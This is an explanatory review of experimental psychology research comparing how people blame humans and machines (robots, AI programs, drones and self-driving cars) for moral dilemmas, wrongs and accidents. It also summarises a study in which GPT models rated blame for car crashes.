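The effects are also small. Komatsu and colleagues cite an earlier American series with over 3,000 participants in which the average interaction was d = 0.25. Malle and Scheutz worked on all of this research, and Komatsu is a co-author of the 2025 series, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

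### Dilemmas without the gap

Researchers outside this group have found a partly different pattern. In the first experiment of *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants blamed the AI program more than the railway worker even when the program threw the switch. Sympathy for a man who cannot act does not explain this result.

The second experiment, with 194 students, used the footbridge dilemma. Students blamed agents considerably more for pushing than for refraining, but whether the agent was a human or an AI made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, students read both stories. The table gives the average blame out of 100.

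| Dilemma | Human acts | AI acts | Human refrains | AI refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, first experiment | 31.4 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 41.6 |
| Footbridge, second experiment | 52.3 | 54.0 | 39.2 | 36.9 |
| Trolley, third experiment | 47.7 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 44.4 |
| Footbridge, third experiment | 62.0 | 56.9 | 41.2 | 38.9 |

The trolley ratings in the third experiment look much more like the mine train results. People blamed the AI about 10 points more than the human for refraining and slightly less for acting. But no interaction between agent and action reached significance, so the resemblance may be due to chance. The evidence that the agent mattered more in the trolley case than in the footbridge case was also only suggestive (p = 0.061).

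The researchers draw on the theory that people judge moral dilemmas through two processes, one emotional and automatic, the other slower and more deliberate. They suggest that throwing a switch provokes little emotion, so people can consider whether an AI should be making such a decision at all, while pushing a man to his death provokes so much emotion that people focus on the act and hardly notice who did it. The researchers did not measure emotion or attention, and they call their interpretations speculation. A simpler explanation may be that readers found it hard to picture an "artificial intelligence program" pushing anyone off a bridge.

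Scheutz and Malle got a similar result in a story without the bridge. They rewrote the mine train story so that hitting the lone miner slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the others. The 199 participants assigned 41.6 points of blame for diverting the train and 21.5 for refraining, with no detectable difference between human and robot.

Perhaps a human who refuses to use someone as a tool needs no excuse, since many people think refusing is right. But students still gave him about 40 points of blame for refusing in the footbridge case, so an excuse could still have reduced his blame. The experiments may also simply have been too small. Both had only about fifty people per version, which gives less than a 50% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the chute study (d = 0.36 for inaction).

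Scheutz and Malle also asked each participant to judge both the human and the robot, one after the other. Of those who judged the human first, 14% called his inaction wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that participants held the human to a higher standard after seeing the robot, because standing by now looked like passive machine behaviour. If so, people may be more lenient towards a human when they have no machine to compare him with.

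*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports two studies in which people blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who conformed to it. The difference was the same for humans and machines, and humans received no special leniency. This need not contradict the other findings. In a dilemma every choice violates some norm, so people's verdict depends heavily on which reasons they accept. When an agent plainly breaks a rule for no good reason, neither a human nor a machine has much of a reason for people to accept.

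### People who will not blame a machine

The most serious objection to the first drone-strike study is that the researchers excluded everyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent. They identified these participants by searching their written explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and "merely programmed". They excluded 29% of the people who had read about the AI and 51% of those who had read about the drone, so the findings about the drone come from about half of the people who judged it.

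Malle and colleagues reply that most of the excluded participants gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would lower its average blame but would not change how people judged cancelling compared with launching. Their reasoning holds for this study. If people blame a machine equally for both decisions, adding zeros to both groups lowers the two averages by the same amount, so they stay equal.

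However, the exclusion matters a great deal for the claim that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing. In the chute experiment, Komatsu and colleagues left out 21% of the participants who had read about a robot. Suppose these participants had all given the robot zero blame and were split evenly between its two decisions. Including them would have lowered the robot's blame for leaving the chute shut from 23.7 to about 18.6, and its gap with the human from 9.4 points to 4.3. The robot's blame for opening the chute would have fallen from 42.4 to about 33.3, well below the human's 41.2. The interaction between agent and decision would grow, but it would mostly reflect leniency towards a robot that acts.

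Another problem, which the reply does not address, is that the researchers removed people only from the machine groups. This partly undoes the random assignment. People who would have refused to blame a drone are still in the pilot group, and their answers don't identify them. If they also tend to be stricter about military discipline, for example, then part of the gap in blame between pilot and drone comes from differences between the people in the two groups. Researchers could avoid this by asking everyone beforehand whether a machine can be a moral agent and dropping the sceptics from every group.

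The drone-strike result therefore applies only to people who accept that a machine can deserve blame. The share of people who accept this seems to depend on the machine and the country. The exclusion rate averaged 32% in the three American studies by Malle and Scheutz. In the chute experiment, it was 25% among American participants and 19% among Japanese participants. These figures date from 2021 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and the rates may have changed since.

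Some people seem to think that a robot can have moral duties but should not be blamed for breaking them. In the first Japanese experiment, 7% of those who read about the robot rejected it as a moral agent when they explained what it was permitted to do, but 15% did so when they explained how much blame it deserved.

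## How perceived mind and intention change the verdict

In the mine train and drone-strike stories, the agent clearly makes a decision. In many other stories, readers have to infer whether the agent meant to do what it did, and they tend to answer differently for a machine than for a human.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 80 randomized comparisons involving 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant read about either a human or a machine acting in otherwise identical stories. People judged machines more harshly when someone was physically hurt or a risky decision failed, and judged humans more harshly for plagiarism, biased hiring and misuse of the national flag.

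Hidalgo and colleagues explain this pattern with two principles, one of which concerns how much intention people see. People tend to think that a human either fully meant to do something or didn't mean it at all, so their ratings of human intention cluster at the two ends of the scale. Their ratings of machine intention cluster around the middle. People therefore fully excuse a human who causes an accident, but only partly excuse a machine. When the act looks deliberate, they no longer excuse the human but still partly excuse the machine.

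The other principle is that people judge a human's act by the combination of harm and intention, but judge a machine's act mainly by the harm. Hidalgo and colleagues think this also explains why people want machines to save the larger number in a dilemma. But when they reran the mine train story with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the expected direction, and it was not statistically significant.

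### A disturbed grave and stolen lyrics

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) describes an experiment with 625 British participants that used eight of the book's stories and a new one. In one story, Alice excavates a building site and doesn't notice that she is digging through a grave. In another, a record label hires Alice to write lyrics, and she plagiarizes lesser-known artists. Some participants read that Alice was a human and others that she was a machine. They rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each of her actions was.

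The researchers used these ratings to estimate how wrongness depends on harm and intention, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

H: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention

Machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

The last term in each formula is the extra wrongness of doing harm on purpose. To see how the two principles work together, suppose readers rate both stories as maximally harmful (harm = 1) and perceive the levels of intention listed in the table. The formulas come from the experiment, but these inputs are invented.

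| Story | Agent | Intention readers see | Resulting wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | Human | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Grave | Machine | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Lyrics | Human | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Lyrics | Machine | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Readers judge the machine more harshly than the human in the accident and more leniently in the plagiarism example, for different reasons. Nearly all the leniency comes from seeing less intention in the machine. If readers saw an intention of 0.9 in the plagiarizing machine too, its act would score 0.87, almost as much as the human's. In the accident, the machine would still score 0.57 if readers saw an intention of only 0.1 in it, well above the human's 0.42. Most of that gap comes from the greater weight people give to harm when a machine causes it.

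Under the 2022 formulas, going from no intention to full intention raises the judged wrongness of a severe harm by 0.37 points for a machine and 0.60 points for a human. Intention therefore counts for less with a machine, but these figures don't support Hidalgo's claim in his popular summary for Scientific American, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines.

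The formulas also fit machines less well. Harm and intention together account for about half of the variation in how wrong people considered the human's acts, but only 27% for the machines' acts. Because the same participants rated harm, intention and wrongness, the formulas cannot show whether people saw intention before or after they condemned the act.

### Wrongs that imply a motive

Discrimination is a good test of the intention account because people usually attribute it to someone's prejudice. Hidalgo and colleagues' book includes stories about biased hiring, admissions and promotions. Participants judged the biased human more harshly than the biased machine, but also gave the human more credit for correcting a bias. Across the book's stories about unfairness, differences in perceived intention explained most of the extra harshness towards humans.

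Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, cite a 2019 article by Bigman and colleagues for a similar claim. On this view, people take less offence at discrimination by a machine because they hesitate to attribute prejudiced motives to something with only part of a mind.

People also judge machines more leniently for wrongs encountered in real life. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took encounters in which people in earlier research thought an AI had done something wrong, and wrote nearly identical versions with a human wrongdoer. Participants rated the humans' behaviour as more wrong and more intentional, and the humans as more blameworthy. In their explanations, they often described the AI as programmed and therefore as not intending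 the result. They saw the humans either as fully responsible or as having made an innocent mistake, which matches the two clusters that Hidalgo and colleagues describe.

A second study produced the same results. Some participants also saw the contrasting version, so they knew about the AI when they judged the human, or about the human when they judged the AI. This made no significant difference. In the mine train story, however, people seemed to judge a human's inaction more harshly after judging a robot's. These findings don't directly conflict, because the two studies used different wrongs and comparisons.

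One weakness of this method is that all the incidents originally involved AI systems. People in earlier surveys had reported, for example, recommendation algorithms that showed objectionable content to children. A program can do this by crudely predicting what a child wants to watch, but a person who did it would look either malicious or very careless. Replacing the AI with a person may therefore make the act look more deliberate than most human wrongs of the same kind.

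Maninger and Shank started instead from human wrongs. They used a version of moral foundations theory that sorts wrongs into six types: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In their second study, 281 people each read six one-sentence scenes, all about humans or all about machines. In one scene, a dog trainer or a dog-training robot jabs a dog to make it do tricks.

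| Participants' average answer | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Ability to change the outcome (1 to 4) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Share who saw the act as intentional | 81.7% | 44.2% |

The gap in blame is about ten times the gap in wrongness. People mostly agreed that jabbing the dog was wrong but were reluctant to blame the robot for it.

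Judgments of wrongness differed reliably between humans and machines for only two of the six types, harm and subversion. In one subversion scene, a person turns up the television while their boss is talking about his military service; in the machine version, a smart home system does this to its user. Participants said nothing morally wrong had happened in 39% of their answers about subversive machines and 18% of those about subversive humans. People may not see a machine as disrespecting a hierarchy unless it belongs to one, which fits the idea that they place a drone outside the chain of command.

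Unfairness is harder to fit into the intention account. Participants considered unfair acts about equally wrong whether a human or a machine did them. However, these scenes involved bribes, a biased referee, a judge with a conflict of interest and a polling place that favoured one party. None involved prejudice against a group, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on discrimination. It suggests that leniency toward machines applies to particular motives rather than to unfairness in general.

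Maninger and Shank also tested whether the components of the Path Model could explain the gap in blame. After they adjusted for perceived ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness, only a small overall difference remained. Machines got slightly more blame than humans for unfairness and slightly less for betrayal, with no reliable difference for the other four types. They conclude that people blame machines and humans equally for direct harm, but this is true only after the adjustment, since machines got less blame in the raw ratings.

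The adjustment also gave some support to the idea that people grant machines fewer justifications. Having a good reason lowered blame less for a machine than for a human, although the effect was small. Participants rated blame before they answered the questions about ability and intention, which is a problem for the whole analysis. Someone who had just given a robot no blame might then have called its act unintentional to be consistent.

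### The robot that knew

If people excuse machines because they see less of a mind in them, they should be less lenient when they are told what the machine knew. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested this with 513 Americans, using a story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether it harms anyone. In some, a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, and in others, heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody is harmed.

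Participants considered the act about equally wrong for all three agents. They called the pollution wrong when Jarvis knew about it and not wrong when he didn't, and this held for the robot as much as for the human.

Participants also attributed about the same knowledge and desire to all three. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech, so they offered other wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants did not prefer these weaker wordings for the robot. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people always see a machine's mind as a weaker version of a human's. People may accept that a robot knows something if they are simply told that it does.

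Blame was less equal. The company got about as much as the human in every version, but the robot got less than both whenever people fell ill. The robot even got less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this an "inverse outcome effect", since bad outcomes usually increase blame. They had not predicted it, and the evidence is weak, with about 43 people per version and p-values of 0.047 when the robot knew and 0.078 when it didn't. They favour the explanation that once people have been hurt, observers look for a human who is really responsible instead of blaming the robot.

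This seems to contradict the principle that people judge machines by their outcomes, but the findings could both be right if a worse outcome makes a machine's act seem more wrong and also makes people look elsewhere for someone to blame. Hidalgo and colleagues explained judgments of wrongness by comparing stories that people found more or less harmful. Stuart and Kneer kept the act the same, changed only the weather, and found the clearest effect on blame. An experiment could test this explanation by varying the outcomes of several acts and asking about both wrongness and blame.

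In the version where the robot knew and people fell ill, participants also rated its knowledge somewhat lower than the human's, though the story described both as knowing. Perhaps they blamed the robot less because they doubted its knowledge, or perhaps blaming it less led them to rate its knowledge lower.

### Adding agency and adding feeling

Zhang and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing how much mind the machine seemed to have. They wrote four descriptions of the machine version of Alice, one for each combination of high or low agency (planning and acting) and high or low experience (feeling). Each participant read one description, rated Alice's mental capacities and then judged the same nine stories.

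People judged the machine more like the human when it had more agency. The table shows the results of the researchers' simplified formulas for the most severe harm.

| Agent | Wrongness with no intention | Wrongness with full intention |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged the low-agency machine much more harshly than the human for an accident and more leniently for a deliberate wrong. Both gaps nearly closed when the machine had high agency. The gap between human and machine, averaged over every combination of harm and intention, was 0.068 points for low agency and 0.030 for high agency.

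This is the best evidence here that perceived mind changes the verdict, because the researchers controlled the descriptions. The result also makes sense. If readers think a machine can plan and act, they can consider whether it meant to do harm and judge it more or less harshly as a result. Otherwise, they have little to judge it by except the damage.

The finding about experience is weaker. Zhang and colleagues left experience out of the simplified formulas because none of its effects held up in both of their statistical models. For example, experience increased the weight of harm in one model and reduced it in the other, though the reduction was not significant. The lack of a consistent effect does not show that feeling makes no difference. The researchers add that all their stories were about agents doing things, which may favour agency, and that particular feelings such as guilt or remorse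 could still matter.

*Hazardous machinery* also suggests that people blame a machine more when they see more agency in it. Participants read about accidents, such as one in a car factory where a metal rod being moved by a machine impales a worker's shoulder. In the first two studies, calling the machine an "autonomous robot" raised ratings of both agency and blame by only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, a military robot was involved in a civilian's death, and people saw more agency in the robot and blamed it more when it was more sophisticated.

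Participants in the second study also rated whether the machine could feel. The new label hardly changed these ratings, so differences in perceived feeling cannot explain why the "robot" got more blame. But this result doesn't show how people would judge a robot if they believed it had feelings.

These two lines of work seem to conflict on the effect of agency. In *Hazardous machinery*, more agency meant more blame for an accident. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, more agency made a severe accident less wrong, at 0.41 compared with 0.58. Both could be true under the Path Model. People consider blaming something only if it seems to have some agency, so a factory machine described as a "robot" gets more blame. Once people treat something as an agent, they can also excuse it for what it didn't intend. This explanation is untested because Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about blame.

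### Metal faces and human faces

A robot's appearance may also affect how much of a mind people see in it. In their three studies of the mine train dilemma, Malle and Scheutz illustrated the story with drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or an AI without a robot body. The text about the two robots was identical.

The first experiment had 633 participants. When the scenario was worded neutrally, people blamed the human 20 points more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. They blamed the humanoid robot 10 points more for diverting it, but the mechanical robot 7 points less. When the wording included directing the train "toward the single miner", people no longer judged the human and the mechanical robot differently.

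The researchers tentatively conclude that people treat a robot more like a human when it looks like one, but the evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, the pattern of judgments differed reliably between the mechanical robot and the human, but not between the humanoid robot and the human. However, the difference between the two robots could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A second experiment with 941 participants failed to replicate the pattern. A third, with 423, found results in the original direction, but the difference between the human and the mechanical robot was not statistically significant in the illustrated versions (p = 0.08).

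The AI looked the least human of all, yet people's blame for it followed the same pattern as their blame for humans. Malle and Scheutz suggest that most people had no clear picture of an "AI" and fell back on their general sense of right and wrong. That was in 2016, and people who now use chatbots every day may well have a clear picture of one.

Other researchers have found that people can judge a robot more harshly for looking human. The "uncanny valley" is the unease many people feel when a robot looks almost human. In an earlier study that Laakasuo describes, participants saw pictures of faces and judged decisions by robots that looked almost human as less moral, whatever the robots decided. He calls this effect the moral uncanny valley.

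In his own 2023 experiment, how people judged creepy robots depended on what the robots decided. The 624 participants saw photographs of four robots and a human, and rated their decisions in footbridge-style dilemmas. When the agent sacrificed someone to save others, participants judged the decision as less moral if it came from one of the two creepiest robots. The human scored about 0.36 points higher than these robots on a seven-point scale, a difference right at the threshold of statistical significance. But when the agent refused to sacrifice anyone, the creepy robots got more approval than the others.

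The robot that contributed most to this pattern looked fairly mechanical and was not the most humanlike of the four. Adjusting for how much mind people saw in each agent barely changed the results, while adjusting for creepiness removed the effect for sacrifices but not for refusals. Laakasuo suggests that people react to a mismatch between their moral expectations of a robot and its decision. Both this explanation and the idea that creepiness matters more than perceived mind are exploratory.

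The two sets of studies differ in too many ways for their results to contradict each other directly. Malle and Scheutz used drawings, asked about blame and had the agent operate a switch or a chute. Laakasuo used photographs, asked how moral the decision was and put the agent in more personal dilemmas. He considers the type of dilemma the most likely reason for the conflicting results. The pictures may matter too, since he found no effect in a second study where 221 library visitors saw computer-generated faces. Until someone tests the same pictures with both kinds of dilemma, there is little basis for predicting whether a more human face will make people judge a robot more or less harshly.

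### When the machine is a partner

Most of this evidence comes from people reading about strangers. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies in which participants themselves interacted, or imagined interacting, with either a human or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, a virtual character or a robot. The human and artificial partners performed the task equally well. The meta-analysis combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies.

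People attributed less agency to artificial partners than to human ones (a medium-to-large difference) and held them less responsible for outcomes (a medium difference). They also treated artificial partners less generously and felt less bound by moral standards towards them. Yet they did equally well at the tasks with either kind of partner, and the studies detected no difference in trust. These results make it unlikely that low ratings of machine agency come only from the use of short stories about imaginary robots. They also show that people can rely on a machine without holding it as responsible as they would a human.

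The meta-analysis cannot establish whether people hold machines less responsible *because* they see less agency in them, since Zhou and colleagues analysed the two outcomes separately. The 468 effect sizes cover 23 kinds of response, so only some concern agency or responsibility. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare accidents with deliberate wrongs, and Hidalgo and colleagues expect the direction of the difference to change between the two. Responsibility is also not the same as blame, and a participant who shares a task with a partner may have a stake in who gets the credit or the fault.

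The results also varied widely between studies for many of the ratings people gave their partners, so an average can hide cases with no difference or a much larger one. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, and the eligible systems ranged from simple rule-based programs and robots secretly operated by humans to generative AI. An average over such a mixture is weak evidence of how people judge a current system that can plan a task, carry it out and explain its reasons afterwards.

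## Who is judged more harshly for the same accident

People tend to judge machines more harshly than humans for harm that neither intended. Psychologists have tested this mostly with car crashes, because automated cars already share the roads with human drivers. In most of their experiments, participants blame the automated driver more, but in a few they blame both about equally or blame the human more.

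### One driver, one mistake

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake causes a crash. Some participants read about a human driver and others about a machine, in either simple or complex traffic. A second study, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, such as a stationary vehicle that a driver can only pass by illegally crossing the central line.

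Participants blamed the machine more than the human in both studies (p = 0.011 and p = 0.006). The researchers acknowledge that the gap may seem small on a 100-point scale, and the difficulty of the situation mattered far more. In the second study, average blame per crash was about 73 points in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed the machine more even in novel situations, where humans improvise better. The second study was inconclusive only for simple situations.

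In an experiment by Hong (2020), 284 participants judged a crash in which the driver was either an AI or a human and the victim either lived or died. They blamed the AI more than the human and assigned more blame when the victim died.

Liu and Du (2022) found a similar gap in China with a semi-automated car, in which a human and an automated system share the driving. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, reanalysed the answers of 325 people who had read about a fatal crash in such a car. Participants rated the automated system's blame at 7.9 out of 10 when it caused the crash, and the human's at 7.4 when the human did. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants in this research also wanted the victim to get more compensation when the automated system caused the crash.

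The Chinese result comes from an uneven comparison. For the machine, participants judged how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", so they weighed a lone driver against a machine and a company together. The faults also differed. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the story attributed the machine's crash to a malfunction and the human's to inattentiveness.

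Legal training may not remove the tendency. Rachlinski and Wistrich studied 967 trial judges and concluded that the judges were biased against self-driving vehicles.

People may blame a self-driving car more than a human driver mainly when they know little about the crash. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to investigate a collision at a busy junction, caused by either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car. Knowing almost nothing about how it happened, participants first gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame and the taxi driver 59.8 (d = 0.16). They then learned whether the driver, human or AI, wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it and tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference disappeared.

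This average combines accidents with deliberate crashes, so it does not show that people stop thinking the worst of a machine once they have the facts. Learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by about 12 points for the taxi driver and only 6 for the car. If overall blame was equal, the car would still have received roughly 3 points more when the crash was unintentional, and the taxi driver roughly 3 points more when it was deliberate. That would match the contrast that Hidalgo and colleagues found between accidents and intended wrongs. The 3-point differences are rough estimates, since Stojilović and colleagues did not report a separate comparison for accidents.

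### Two drivers, two mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found nearly the opposite in a survey of almost 5,000 people. In their stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver is in charge and the other can step in. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises the survey for the public in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

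Awad's result conflicts with Franklin's less than it seems to, because Awad's participants judged two drivers of the same car. Franklin and colleagues compared two separate crashes, one with a human driver and one with a machine driver, so their participants had no second driver to blame.

The designs differ in both the number of drivers and the number of mistakes, and Liu and Du's experiment helps separate their effects. Their car also had two drivers, but only one of them caused the crash, and participants blamed the machine more. If that result is sound despite its wording, a second driver is not enough to make people lenient towards the machine unless a human also makes a mistake.

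A second culprit should draw some blame away from the first, whether the first is a human or a machine. Meier and colleagues found this in the last of three studies, in which a human and a machine each contributed to a harm. When participants blamed one more, they blamed the other less. This worked the same way for both, so it cannot explain why the machine is blamed less when it shares control of a car with a human.

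The human's role might explain the difference. A person who shares the driving with an automated system is often there to catch its errors, so people may expect them to answer for its errors as well as their own. In Meier's studies the human and the machine acted autonomously, so neither was supervising the other. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that such expectations can be unreasonable, because drivers struggle to take over with little warning when the automation fails.

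The result also depends on whom participants judge in place of the machine. In McManus, Mesick and Rutchick's *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, participants blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the mere user of an autonomous one. Both people in that comparison are human, and one of them wasn't driving, so the finding doesn't show leniency towards self-driving cars themselves.

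No study has yet compared all the versions using the same crash and the same wording, while varying whether there are one or two drivers and one or two mistakes. The number of mistakes is therefore the most likely reason for the opposite results, but this is unconfirmed.

### When blame follows the broken norm

In Meier's three studies, participants based blame on the norm that was broken, not on whether a human or a machine broke it. The studies had 628 participants in total and covered automated driving, medicine and military decisions. The researchers conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans once they see the machines as autonomous.

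This result deserves as much attention as the studies that found a gap, particularly because it holds across three fields, not just driving. When a story makes clear that someone broke a rule, readers rely less on their ideas about machines. Many crash stories leave the fault open, and in the taxi study the gap was clearest when participants had the least information.

Meier's studies, which averaged about 210 participants each, may also have been too small to find a gap of the usual size. If each person judges only one agent, researchers need about 430 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the Chinese experiment (d = 0.27), and over 1,200 for the one in the taxi study. Meier's studies make a large general bias against machines unlikely, but they could have missed a difference of a few points.

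### Does the machine fail at what it should do well?

In the view of Franklin and colleagues, their results refute the explanation that people judge machines more harshly because they expect them to drive better than humans. After the stories, participants rated how much they had expected a mistake, and their ratings were higher for machines than for humans (5.35 compared with 5.02). They also rated the same situations as more difficult for machines, which should have lowered the machines' blame.

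That claim is too strong, because participants answered after reading about five crashes in a row, which could have lowered anyone's opinion of the driver. Someone who thinks machines are worse drivers overall may also still expect them to be better at particular things, such as braking quickly.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues asked 206 people in Britain to imagine riding as a passenger through six dangerous situations. The driver was either an experienced human or an advanced computer system, each with "an impeccable safety record". Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six situations, including one where a child runs out from between parked cars. They blamed the human more in the sixth, where pedestrians step out from in front of a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver to see the bus and realise that its passengers may be about to cross.

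In a second experiment, with 200 people, the researchers wrote four situations, each with and without a good warning sign. In one, a pedestrian at the edge of the pavement either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backwards. Participants blamed the human more when there was a good warning and the machine more when there wasn't. The effect was small (p = 0.032), but the researchers had predicted it.

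People may blame a machine driver for reacting too slowly and a human driver for not understanding the situation, because they think each is good at those things. This fits the Path Model, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether the agent could have foreseen and prevented it. But the researchers inferred these expectations from the pattern of blame and did not ask participants what each driver could have foreseen.

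Other results don't fit so well. Humans should handle novel situations better than machines, yet Franklin's participants still blamed the machine more in them. In the taxi study, participants learned directly whether the driver was capable of preventing the crash, and they gave slightly more blame to drivers who were not. Perhaps they thought that a driver with so little ability, human or machine, should not have been on the road.

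### Other explanations for the gap

People may also find it easier to imagine the machine doing better. People know roughly how fast a startled person can brake, but few know what a car's software could have done, and they can always suppose that better engineers would have prevented the crash. If so, they should see the machine as more of a cause, as Franklin's participants did. But the researchers note that this finding leaves open why participants saw it that way. None of these experiments asked participants to finish the sentence "If only...", which would be a simple way to find out what they imagine.

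People might judge a human driver less harshly because the mistake is familiar. Most drivers know what it is like to look away for a second, and some of Franklin's participants said they drew on their own driving experience. If familiarity explains the gap, the gap should be widest in simple traffic, where lapses are presumably most familiar, but the second study was inconclusive there. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation. A proper test could compare drivers with people who have never driven, or regular robotaxi passengers with people who have never seen one.

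There is more direct evidence that the outcome matters. Each participant in the six-situation experiment judged three versions of every situation: a near miss, a crash without injuries and a crash with injuries. They blamed the machine more than the human only when there was a crash. In the follow-up, participants even tended to blame the human more for near misses. This agrees with the earlier finding that harm counts for more when a machine causes it by accident. However, participants in Liu and Du's research judged the automated system more harshly whether the victim was injured or killed, so it may matter whether there is harm but not how bad it is. And in Stuart and Kneer's story, the robot that polluted the groundwater got less blame if people fell ill than if they didn't.

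Liu and Du favour an emotional explanation, that people blame machines more because crashes caused by machines upset them more. Their participants rated their negative feelings at 7.8 out of 10 for the machine's crash and 7.0 for the human's. But when Chu and colleagues gave 259 Chinese adults a new crash story, the human and machine versions upset people equally, and the machine still got more blame. The gap in blame can therefore exist without stronger feelings, though they may add to it in some cases.

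### Language models as judges

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the same tendency. In 2023, Chu and colleagues gave crash stories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated each new chat as a separate participant. For the crash from Liu and Du's experiment, GPT-4 gave the automated system and its manufacturer 9.0 points of blame and the human driver 8.3. GPT-3.5's blame ratings did not differ reliably between the two.

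Since that study could have been in the models' training data, the researchers also used their new story. In it, a vehicle working for a supermarket loses control after swerving to avoid another that suddenly changes lanes, and it kills a pedestrian on the pavement. The table shows average blame on the same ten-point scale.

| Who judged | Machine driver | Human driver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 |
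| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 |

GPT-4 assigned more blame to the machine than to the human, and the gap was about twice as large as in people's ratings. GPT-3.5 also assigned more blame to the machine this time, but only GPT-4 did so consistently. For both the models and the people, the machine's blame again included its manufacturer's. Each model's average is precise because it comes from over a hundred chats per story, but those chats are a sample of one model's answers, not of a population.

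The two models' judgments only partly matched people's. Chu and colleagues also gave the models four accidents from Hidalgo and colleagues' book, all caused by bad luck such as a falling tree. Like people, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human's. But people also rated the car's action as more intentional and the car as more responsible, whereas GPT-4 rated the action as less intentional and, in two of the four accidents, the car as less responsible. In their explanations, the models wrote that a car has no intentions and that its developers share the responsibility, though these explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at their ratings.

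Both models are now several generations old, and more recent research has mostly addressed a different question. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested models, including some that reason at length before answering, on up to 10,000 dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, such as a young person or an elderly one. It measured how far the models' preferences were from those of humans. A model could agree closely with people on whom to save but not on whom to blame, so GPT-4's result remains a poor guide to what a current chatbot would say about a crash.

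### Robotaxis on real roads

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school and the children nearby.

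The company defended the car's reactions, while the regulator asked whether it had shown enough foresight. Participants in a study by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues drew much the same distinction, although they expected foresight mainly of humans. A human who drove too fast past a school at drop-off time would face the regulator's question too, so the question is not evidence of a double standard.

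The public can react strongly to much smaller harms. When a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular shop cat in San Francisco, in October 2025, residents built a shrine and a city politician called for local votes on driverless cars. Human drivers often kill cats without this kind of reaction. But a robotaxi, unlike an individual driver, belongs to a fleet that runs the same software, and a protest against it may be more about the company's presence in the city than the accident.

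In other cases, people have blamed the human. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian two years later, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Individual crashes can therefore be selected to illustrate a bias in either direction.

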